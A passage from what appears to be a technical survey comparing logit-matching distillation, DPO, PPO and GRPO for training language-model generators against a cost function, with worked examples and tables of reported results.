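Logit matching trains the generator to copy a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so it can learn much more from each text than it would by copying the text alone. This works well if the teacher already produces low-cost outputs. A cost function alone doesn't provide such a teacher, and computing the right probabilities from the cost is as hard as the original problem.

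### Matching probabilities

A language model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these raw scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$,

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so in practice matching logits means matching probabilities. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, use the standard loss, averaged over the $L$ tokens of a text:

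$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the generator (the "student" in this literature). This version is the forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities. The reverse KL swaps the two models and averages over the student's.

Forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the student reproduces the teacher exactly. A smaller student usually can't, so the choice between them matters. Suppose that at some point in a feature description the teacher gives "naval" and "shipping" a probability of 0.495 each and "cooking" 0.01. One student gives each word a third, and another gives "naval" 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. The forward KL is 0.36 for the first student and 1.59 for the second, so it favours covering both good words, even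 if the student then writes "cooking" a third of the time. The reverse KL is 0.91 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so it favours settling on one good word. If the only aim is a low cost, the reverse KL is usually the better fit, although it reduces variety.

The result also depends on whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that when the student makes an early mistake the teacher never makes, it must continue from text unlike any in its training, and its errors compound. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only computes probabilities for it.

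On-policy distillation often uses the reverse KL, because the sum of the per-token reverse KLs, averaged over the student's own texts, equals the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole outputs. But the direction of the KL can be chosen independently of the text, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) trains separate students for the different combinations. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that regenerating the student's texts throughout training is often unnecessary and can do harm, especially when the teacher and student are poorly aligned. Occasional regeneration was also enough in most of the DPO experiments described earlier.

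### A distribution at every token

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a teacher supplies two million probabilities for a twenty-token description, whereas a hard preference label supplies at most one bit for a pair of descriptions. Most of the teacher's probabilities are close to zero, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Logits-Based Finetuning*, store only the largest few at each position.

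The teacher's probabilities also show where an output goes wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, although the right answer was zero because the ice cubes melt. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began its misleading phrases. DPO would have lowered the probability of the whole text without identifying these tokens.

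However, the wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it. The loss measures how far the student's next-token predictions are from the teacher's, which can have little to do with how much each token affects the cost. Ghita and colleagues had a related problem when they trained models to sort financial headlines into 35 classes. Each output was long reasoning followed by a short label, and training was unstable when every token had equal weight. It became stable when they gave the label half the total weight.

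### Why a cost function supplies no logits

The optimum of the penalised objective, $\pi^*$, is a distribution over whole outputs, but it implies a probability for every next token. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, derive it in terms of rewards. In terms of costs, let $V(y_{\le t})$ be the average of $e^{-C(x,y)/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the text $y_{\le t}$. The total optimal probability of all outputs that begin with this text is

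$$\sum_{y \text{ begins with } y_{\le t}} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-C(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)\, V(y_{\le t})}{Z(x)}$$

Dividing this by the same expression for the text without its last token gives the next-token probability:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

The ideal teacher's logits are therefore the reference model's logits plus $\log V$ for each candidate token. Before the first token, $V$ equals the intractable sum $Z(x)$.

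The average must be taken over the exponential of the negative cost, because averaging the cost itself can change a token's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose that outputs A and C, with costs 2 and 0, begin with the same token, while B, with cost 1, begins with another. Under the reference model, the token shared by A and C leads to an average cost of 1.43, which is worse than B's cost of 1. But its $V$ is 0.382, compared with 0.368 for B's token, so the optimum raises its probability slightly, from 0.7 to 0.708. At the next step, C's probability rises much more, from 0.29 to 0.75.

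Estimating $V$ by sampling requires many scored outputs. With 100 continuations for each of the 100 most likely tokens at each of twenty positions, one description would require 200,000, whereas SAEExplainer's first round used 30,000 for all 5,000 features. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) expresses the same relation through "soft" values, equal to $\beta \log V$. A network could learn to predict these values from scored outputs, but training it would be another way of optimising the cost.

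Cohen and colleagues try an approximation that takes much less computation. They add a fixed correction for each token to the logits at every step. To estimate each correction, they sample outputs from the unchanged model and average $e^{-C/\beta}$ over the places where the token occurs, giving more weight to places where it was unlikely. The approximation is exact only if each token's ideal correction is the same at every position, apart from a constant shared by all tokens at that position. The method improved models' results on mathematics and reasoning tests, but a fixed correction can't make a word more likely in one description and less likely in another.

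DPO avoids both $V$ and $Z(x)$ because it compares finished outputs. Distilled DPO does too, because it matches differences in score rather than token probabilities.

### A larger model as teacher

The simplest teacher is a larger model that already does the task well. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen3 team's results, in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

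In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model, and it scored 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from a trend, the lab estimates that reaching 70% with more supervised training would have taken about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the computation used to generate the teacher's answers is counted. Neither figure includes the computation used to train the teacher.

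Someone has to train the teacher first. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* trained a separate teacher for each task, using supervised training on worked demonstrations and then, where applicable, reinforcement learning. A student also tends to fall short of its teachers. *On-Policy Transition Distillation* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained students on three subject areas, and ordinary on-policy distillation closed about 75% of the gap to the teachers. Also matching how the predictions change from layer to layer raised this to about 90%.

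For feature descriptions, a larger general model may not be a good enough teacher. In the earlier results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the much smaller SAEExplainer outscored both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a student that matched either of them perfectly would have done worse than DPO did. A strong teacher's logits are also often unavailable, as *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, and matching them token by token normally requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

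### The same model with more information

Self-distillation uses one model in both roles. The student has only the question in its prompt, while the teacher's prompt also contains a hint, feedback or an example solution. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The model first writes an answer $y$. Software then adds feedback $f$ to the prompt, such as the error message from a program that crashed, and the same model recomputes its probabilities at every position of the original answer. The student learns to match them:

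$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Training holds the teacher's distribution fixed, because it could otherwise drift towards the student's and stop depending on the feedback. The teacher adds little computation because it generates no text.

With Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. When the only feedback was whether an answer was right, Hübotter and colleagues put a correct attempt at the same question into the teacher's prompt. SDPO then averaged 70.2% accuracy on science and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO did better in some cases, including biology, where it led by three points with both models after five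 hours of training.

A designer could use this method to get logits from a cost function by putting the lowest-cost description found so far, and the activations it produced, into the teacher's prompt. But the teacher's probabilities would depend on how it interprets that context, and lower-cost descriptions might not get higher probabilities.

An improvement from self-distillation is weak evidence that the student learned what was in the information added to the teacher's prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compared teachers given correct solutions in their prompts with teachers given incorrect ones. The resulting students were similar, although supervised fine-tuning on the same two sets of solutions gave different results. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work in which the gains persisted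 even when experimenters replaced or removed the solution.

The optimum is also different. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that self-distillation favours outputs according to how much their probability under the teacher rises when the teacher is given a correct example. Two equally good outputs can therefore have very different probabilities if one resembles the examples more closely. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, adds that the information in a hint helps only if the student can infer it without the hint. It also warns that average scores don't reveal a loss of variety in the model's reasoning.

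*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that a step towards a teacher with a higher expected reward can lower the student's expected reward. In the example where outputs A, B and C have costs of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the student starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher's are 0.1, 0.899 and 0.001. The student's expected cost is 1.3 and the teacher's is 1.10. If the student has a separate adjustable score for every output, the first reverse-KL step makes B more likely, but it lowers the probability of C, the best output, by about three times as much as that of A, the worst. The expected cost therefore rises at first, although it would end at 1.10 if training succeeded. So with logit matching, as with DPO, a lower loss during training doesn't guarantee a lower cost.

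### Two models and the difference between them

A teacher can also come from the contrast between two weaker models. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from the student's own base model and adds the difference between the logits of a better model $\pi^+$ and a worse one $\pi^-$:

$$\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \left(\frac{\pi^+(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

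This is closely related to delta learning. Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum has the same form, with $1/\beta$ in place of $\alpha$ and whole outputs in place of single tokens. The two targets differ because the formula above normalises the probabilities at each token separately, regardless of how the text might continue. Both methods can help only if the difference between the two models reflects quality more than style.

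### Direct comparisons

Experiments that compare DPO with logit matching on the same task are hard to find. The two methods are also similar when the preference pairs favour the teacher's output over the student's. In that case, Pan and colleagues' formula gives DPO the same target as logit matching if beta is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, trained small chat models on pairs of this kind, made from about 50,000 prompts. Nobody scored the answers, and the teacher's always counted as better. Their method uses both the pairs and the teacher's probabilities, by penalising divergence from the reference model with weight $\beta_1$ and from the teacher with weight $\beta_2$. With a cost function in place of their reward, the optimum would be

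$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_1+\beta_2}}\; \pi_T(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1+\beta_2}}\; e^{-C(x,y)/(\beta_1+\beta_2)}$$

The DPO derivation then works as before, with a weighted geometric mean of the two models as the reference. Only the teacher's probability for each whole output matters, so the models don't need the same vocabulary.

One student was Vicuna-7B with 20% of its parameters removed, with the full model as teacher. Another was Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the 7-billion-parameter version as teacher. AlpacaEval measures the win rate against a fixed older model. The other score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against the teacher on 300 new prompts, with GPT-4o as judge.

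| Training | Vicuna, AlpacaEval | Vicuna, against teacher | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, against teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | −50.6 | 65.5 | −61.7 |
| Supervised, teacher's answers | 44.0 | −40.0 | 74.4 | −7.3 |
| DPO | 50.9 | −31.0 | 78.9 | +0.7 |
| DPO, teacher as reference | 53.7 | −9.0 | 78.9 | −5.0 |
| daDPO | 54.0 | −7.3 | 81.5 | +14.0 |
| Teacher itself | 65.7 | 0 | 93.1 | 0 |

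Using the teacher's probabilities gave better results than DPO for both students, but just adding the per-token KL loss to supervised training or to DPO helped in some cases and hurt in others. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that following the teacher can conflict with the preference objective, and adds the teacher's information in a form that leaves the DPO optimum unchanged.

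The trained Qwen student beat the teacher in 161 comparisons and lost in 119, but it didn't surpass the teacher in general, since it scored well below it on AlpacaEval. The gains were smaller when the student came from another model family. Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7 on AlpacaEval after daDPO and 65.3 after DPO. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results against the teacher are unclear, because Zhang and colleagues report daDPO's score as both −55.3 and −53.3, while their counts of wins and losses give −44.7. None of the students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, so the experiment shows that combining the two sources helps, but not which is better by itself.

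A closer comparison comes from Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*. Their teacher is the student's initial version with extra information in its prompt. In their method, PBSD, the teacher and the current student each write an answer, the teacher's counts as chosen, and the student trains with a DPO loss that uses the teacher as the reference model. The main alternative matches the teacher's probabilities on the student's own text. Mathematics is the average over three competitions:

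| Training | 8B model, mathematics | 8B model, tool use | 1.7B model, mathematics | 1.7B model, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 36.9 |
| Supervised | 59.4 | 61.7 | 36.4 | 39.7 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 64.2 | 65.6 | 43.2 | 37.2 |
| PBSD | 65.2 | 72.0 | 44.3 | 44.7 |

PBSD was also ahead with a 4-billion-parameter model. The lead in mathematics is about a point or less, and the 6.4-point lead in tool use amounts to only six examples, because that test has 94. On AIME 2025, probability matching peaked early and then declined while PBSD kept improving, so part of PBSD's lead at the end of training comes from its greater stability.

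Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to a better target, the teacher's distribution reweighted by a hidden reward. That explanation is doubtful, because nothing in training measures such a reward. The labels record only which model wrote each answer, and the average gradient disappears once the student's distribution equals the teacher's. In principle, both methods therefore train the student towards the teacher's distribution, and the experiment mostly compares two ways of reaching it. The experiment doesn't include ordinary DPO, and in mathematics the teacher's prompt contained a reference solution, which would be unavailable in the tasks where a cost function is most useful.

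### Which method suits which source

When there is a good teacher but no cost function, logit matching is the natural choice, preferably on text the student generates. If the teacher's logits are inaccessible, DPO on teacher and student outputs is a reasonable substitute. Matching a fixed teacher limits how good the student can get, because the loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues show a 70-billion-parameter Llama model confusing a person's age in fifteen years with their current age. They correct for such errors by mixing the teacher's probabilities with the correct token, which requires ground truth. In SDPO, the limit can rise because the teacher improves along with the student.

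DPO is better than logit matching when there is a good cost function but no teacher, because logit matching requires one. With DPO, the generator can surpass the outputs it learned from, as SAEExplainer surpassed the descriptions in its warm-up. How far the generator can improve depends on the accuracy of the cost function and its own ability to produce good outputs to compare.

Combining a teacher with the cost function can beat using either alone, but only if the teacher gives the best outputs a non-negligible probability. In the example with costs of 2, 1 and 0, with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both at 0.5, a teacher with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 has an expected cost of 0.9. Combining it with the cost function gives the student an expected cost of 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the cost function alone at a beta of 1. With the earlier teacher, which almost never produces C, the combination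 reaches only 1.07. A safer procedure is to match the teacher first and then run DPO on the measured costs, with the matched student as the reference model and a beta small enough to let the student move away from the teacher's errors.

If neither is available, two models of known relative quality can still provide a direction for improvement, through delta learning or the difference between their logits. But without a cost function, the designer can't measure whether the student has improved.

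A designer who has a cost function can also use it to decide whether to match a teacher. Training the generator to match the teacher should not be expected to achieve a lower average cost than the teacher's own, which can be measured on a few hundred inputs. If the best of six samples from the generator for each input already has a lower average cost than the teacher, the generator's own samples are the better source of training data.

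## When is reinforcement learning on the cost itself better?

If a cost function can score any output, its designer doesn't have to turn costs into preference pairs. Reinforcement learning can lower the expected cost directly by following the score-function gradient, but the gradient estimates are noisy and need new samples at every update. PPO and GRPO are the standard ways to reduce the noise. Experiments since 2024 suggest that the choice between reinforcement learning and DPO usually matters less than whether the samples are new or old.

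### PPO: a learned baseline and clipped updates

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, trains a second network, the value network, alongside the generator. The value network predicts the final reward from a partly written output, and this prediction serves as the baseline. A token's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. For example, if the value network predicts an activation of 20 after "references to" and 5 after "references to naval", then in the simplest version "naval" gets an advantage of −15.

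PPO also makes several updates on each batch of samples, because sampling is slow. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated generator, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by $\rho_t$, its current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

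where $A_t$ is the advantage and the clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the gradient remains and can correct the mistake. Clipping thus limits how far one noisy batch can move the generator.

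### GRPO: a comparison within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced with the forecasting experiments, needs no value network. For a group of $N$ outputs with average cost $\bar C$, the advantages are

$$A_i = \frac{\bar C - C_i}{\text{std}(C_1, \dots, C_N)}$$

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so it does not isolate the words that raised the cost. It uses the same clipping as PPO, and a separate KL penalty keeps the generator near the reference model.

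In the earlier example, six descriptions of a feature scored 40, 36, 33, 20, 5 and 0. GRPO would give them advantages of 1.15, 0.89, 0.69, −0.15, −1.13 and −1.45. GRPO would raise the probability of the description that scored 33 because that score is above average. SAEExplainer's rule for making pairs rejects that description, so DPO would lower its probability.

### What each method needs

| Method | Models in training | Sampling | Calls to the cost function |
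|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Generator (the reference model can run beforehand) | Once, before training | One per output, before training |
| Online DPO | Generator, reference | At least two new outputs per input at each step | One per new output |
| GRPO | Generator, reference | A group of new outputs per input, often 4 to 16 | One per new output |
| PPO | Generator, reference, value network | One or more new outputs per input | One per new output |

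If the cost function is a large model, the last three methods also need it to be running throughout training. The value network is often as large as the generator, and *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, a survey by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), estimates that removing it roughly halves memory and computation. Each DPO update takes less memory than a GRPO update, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, because DPO trains on only two outputs per input.

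For a single pass through the inputs, GRPO needs no more scoring than offline DPO. SAEExplainer scored six descriptions for each of 5,000 features in its first round, and one pass of GRPO with groups of six would need the same 30,000 scores. Offline DPO needs fewer scores when it reuses its pairs. In their chat experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, which is about 47 passes. Scoring one set of samples and reusing it throughout would take about a forty-seventh as many scores as scoring new samples on every pass. Updating the sampling model only every ten steps doesn't reduce the number of new samples to score.

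*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) finds that, across scales, sampling accounts for much of the compute used in training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Some of that sampling is wasted. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with groups of eight samples, in which a hard question may get eight wrong answers and give the model nothing to learn from, while an easy one gets more samples than it needs.

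Still, the total compute can be modest. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on human preferences between chat answers. Training the generator took about as much compute with GRPO (18.1 GPU-hours) as with offline DPO (18.7), while PPO took 45.6. GRPO and PPO needed another 12.5 hours to train a reward model, which a designer with a cost function could skip. The answers were short, at most 256 tokens, and the DPO figure excludes making the pairs, which already existed.

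### The sentiment experiment of 2023

One experiment in the original DPO paper looks ideal for this question because the true reward was known. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO learned from pairs of continuations, with the one the classifier scored as more positive marked as chosen. Ordinary PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs, while PPO-GT used the classifier's scores directly.

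They carried out 22 runs across all methods, varying how strongly each held the generator to the reference model. After every 100 training steps, they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence, and plotted one against the other. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even PPO-GT.

PPO-GT had more information than DPO and the same objective, so its shortfall must have come from optimisation. The result is therefore evidence about PPO as people ran it in 2023, on a small model and an easy task. Rafailov and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf implementation and a version they tuned themselves, but GRPO did not yet exist. DPO's lead was smaller on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger model and no known reward. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature.

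### Reinforcement learning with a perfect judge

Zhang and Ranganath found the same difficulty when they included PPO in their comparison with theoretical win rates, described earlier. Their judge model labelled the preference data and also determined the final win rates, so its verdicts were correct by definition. For PPO, they used either a reward model learned from the judge's labels or the judge itself. When they used the judge, the reward was either the probability that the new output beat one from the starting model, or the log-odds of that event. The table gives win rates against the starting model, in per cent:

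| Dataset | Reward | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Learned reward model | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| Anthropic HH | Judge, log-odds | 42.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| Anthropic HH | Judge, probability | 65.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 | 45.1 |
| OpenAssistant | Learned reward model | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| OpenAssistant | Judge, log-odds | 49.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
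| OpenAssistant | Judge, probability | 52.1 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 52.3 |

Contrary to theory, the win rate did not rise steadily as beta fell, and a perfect judge did worse than an imitation. With log-odds from the perfect judge, five of the eight models ended up worse than the starting model. Across all the runs, the training loss predicted the win rate far better than beta or the quality of the judge did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the objective was sound but the optimisation was failing, and recommend running reinforcement learning with several random seeds.

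Noise probably explains part of the difference between the two ways of using the judge. Log-odds have no upper limit, and each reward depended on a single random opponent from the starting model. A designer with a cost function needs no opponent, so the rows for the learned reward model are more comparable to that case. Even in those rows, the models fell well short of the theoretical win rate. The study used only PPO, so its results may understate how well GRPO would do.

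Reinforcement learning also has the advantage that its training loss, unlike the DPO loss, was a usable guide to output quality as measured by win rate.

### Fresh samples or a different loss?

Comparing offline DPO with PPO changes both the loss and the source of the samples. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the sample source by using the same loss throughout, IPO, which has a fixed target margin. On four preference datasets, they trained one generator offline on the existing pairs and another online on pairs it sampled during training, labelled by a preference model trained on the existing pairs. Online training therefore had no extra information about what people preferred, yet it gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets.

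To find out why, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run and trained a new generator on the same pairs in random order. On three of the four datasets, this was hardly better than training on the original offline data. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the difference came from when the generator saw each pair. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, which agrees with the later finding that occasional refreshing is enough. Training on better outputs, generated by the finished online model, improved a generator only slightly over its starting point.

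These models were small for 2024, at 770 million parameters, but He and colleagues saw a related pattern with their 7-billion-parameter model. As offline DPO moved the generator further from the reference model, its implicit rewards became steadily better at predicting which of two unseen answers people preferred, but the generator's win rate against the starting model rose and then fell. With GRPO, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range they tested. Tang and colleagues had also found that models trained offline were better at classifying pairs, while those trained online generated better answers.

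Training on the old pairs can fail in this way because they don't constrain outputs they don't contain. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme example with three possible outputs, the third of which the reference model never writes. A generator that writes the third output 90% of the time can minimise the DPO loss. PPO would not produce this generator, because the KL penalty is infinite for an output that the reference model never writes. Real language models give every text some probability, but the penalty is still large. With beta at 0.1, moving 90% of the probability to a text with a reference probability of $10^{-60}$ adds about 12 to the objective. If costs lie between 0 and 1, no reduction in cost could offset that. New samples would help DPO here too, because the third output would soon appear in the pairs and be rejected if it was bad.

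Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments on refreshing the samples, described earlier, complete the separation, because they also included GRPO with the same scorer. The first three columns are accuracy on mathematics tests, and the last two are scores for chat answers with GPT-4o as judge:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
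| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

With the DPO loss, switching from old to new samples raised scores by 5.0 points on Math500 and 23.4 on AlpacaEval 2. With new samples, switching from DPO to GRPO lowered those scores by 0.6 and 3.7 points. GRPO did better on AMC23 and Arena-Hard, so neither loss was consistently ahead. This version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, and its clipping had no effect because every update used new samples. It was essentially the plain score-function gradient with the group's average as its baseline, so the experiment compares that gradient directly with DPO.

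Two variations support the same conclusion. Online DPO's results did not change substantially when Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, instead of picking one of each, or when they added the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. However, online DPO training often diverged suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting. In mathematics, keeping the original reference model throughout could also make the answers collapse to a very short length.

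On the human preference data used by He and colleagues, offline DPO had a win rate of 84.3%, compared with 81.7% for online DPO, 81.6% for GRPO and 80.9% for PPO. Offline DPO learned from the human labels directly, while the other three relied on a reward model that only imitated those labels and whose errors they could exploit. An exact cost function has no such errors, so these results don't contradict the advantage of new samples when one is available. As before, online preference methods and reinforcement learning performed similarly, reaching almost the same reward at each level of divergence when He and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty.

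### Why the loss matters so little

GRPO with two samples is almost the same algorithm as online DPO. Whenever the two costs differ, the advantages are +1 and −1, as noted earlier, so GRPO moves the parameters in the direction

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

The first DPO step on the same pair with a hard label is exactly beta times this. Without the division, the factor is a quarter of the cost gap instead of the constant 1/2. In the first step of DPO with soft labels, the factor is about beta times a quarter of the gap.

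Larger groups are collections of pairs too. Without the division, the update from $N$ samples can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\bar C - C_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i<j} (C_j - C_i)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)$$

Reinforcement learning with a group baseline therefore compares every pair in the group and weights each comparison by its cost gap. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO with the division, when each output is either right or wrong. If $m$ outputs are right and $n$ are wrong, the update is the average difference between a right and a wrong output, multiplied by $\sqrt{mn}/N$.

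That paper calls the two methods equivalent up to positive weights. They start in the same direction, but the weights determine where training ends, so the methods may produce different generators. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, and at a margin of 3 it is about a tenth of its initial value. GRPO's weight stays the same for as long as the generator keeps producing such pairs, and only the separate KL penalty restrains the generator.

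Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO works because of this comparison between good and bad outputs, not because a large group gives an accurate baseline. In their experiments, groups of two performed about as well as groups of 16, with an eighth as many samples and over 70% less training time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that two samples are too few for hard problems, because both will usually fail. If 5% of answers are right, a group of two contains both right and wrong answers in 9.5% of cases, and a group of 16 does in 56%. But the same 16 samples could instead cover eight different problems with two samples each, which would give an average of 0.76 mixed groups, compared with 0.56 from the single group of 16. Small groups may therefore be reasonable even for hard problems, if there are plenty of problems. With a graded cost, two outputs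 seldom tie unless both fail completely.

### Choosing between them

The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when scoring is fast and automatic and the size of the cost matters. Forecasting questions with known outcomes meet both conditions, because a Brier score takes almost no time to compute and its large penalties discourage overconfidence. To preserve the size of the cost, the designer should either leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation or use online DPO with a loss that keeps the cost gap.

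When scoring is slow, pairs made in advance are the better choice, because online training has to wait for scores before it can continue. If people check biographies for accuracy and each batch takes a day, 1,500 steps of online training would take about four years. Refreshing the samples every 100 steps would reduce this to 15 waits, if enough people could score the larger batches, and offline DPO needs only one.

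Expensive scoring has a similar effect even when it is fast. At a dollar per score, scoring two outputs for each of 1,000 inputs costs $2,000. Scoring two new outputs per input on each of 47 passes would cost about $94,000. A designer with a fixed budget would probably do better with a few rounds of DPO, and could spend part of the savings on more inputs.

A cost that only ranks outputs is a reason to train on pairs, but the pairs can be newly generated. Online DPO needs to know only which output is better, and so does GRPO when it uses two samples and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* shows that the group-based form of reinforcement learning can also use outdated samples if the designer limits the size of the updates and controls which data the generator learns from.

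The correction for outdated samples becomes less reliable as outputs grow longer, because the exact weight for a whole output is the product of its token ratios. If every token has become 2% more likely, the weight is 1.5 for a twenty-token description and about 52 for 200 tokens of reasoning. PPO and GRPO avoid extreme weights by correcting each token separately. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof justifying this for PPO doesn't apply to GRPO, which gives one advantage to the whole output, so they used GRPO only with new samples.

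Limited engineering capacity is the last good reason to use offline pairs. He et al. had to modify a standard PPO implementation in five ways to keep it stable, including training the value network for 50 steps before the generator and penalising answers that never ended. Lanchantin et al. used 32 GPUs for training and at least 8 more for sampling, with software to keep the two copies of the model synchronised. Offline DPO separates sampling, scoring and training, so a small team can check the output of each stage before starting the next. SAEExplainer, for instance, needed only a few hours per round. If the average cost of new outputs stops falling, sampling another round is the first thing to try, because in these experiments new samples improved results more than changing the loss did.

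## Where does the cost come from, and how far can it be trusted?

DPO and reinforcement learning both lower whatever cost the designer supplies, even where that cost is wrong. Some tasks come with a direct measurement, such as a feature's activation or the outcome of a forecast event. For a translation, a biography or a summary, the designer has to build a substitute, and different kinds of substitute have different errors.

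### Agreement among the model's own samples

The cheapest substitute needs little beyond the generator itself. The designer samples several translations of a sentence and gives each a cost according to how much it differs from the others. Picking the translation with the lowest such cost is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. If $H$ is the set of samples and $L(y', y)$ is the loss from writing $y$ when $y'$ was correct, the cost is

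$$C(x,y) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{y' \in H} L(y', y)$$

This estimates the expected loss of $y$ on the assumption that the generator's own probabilities describe which translation is correct.

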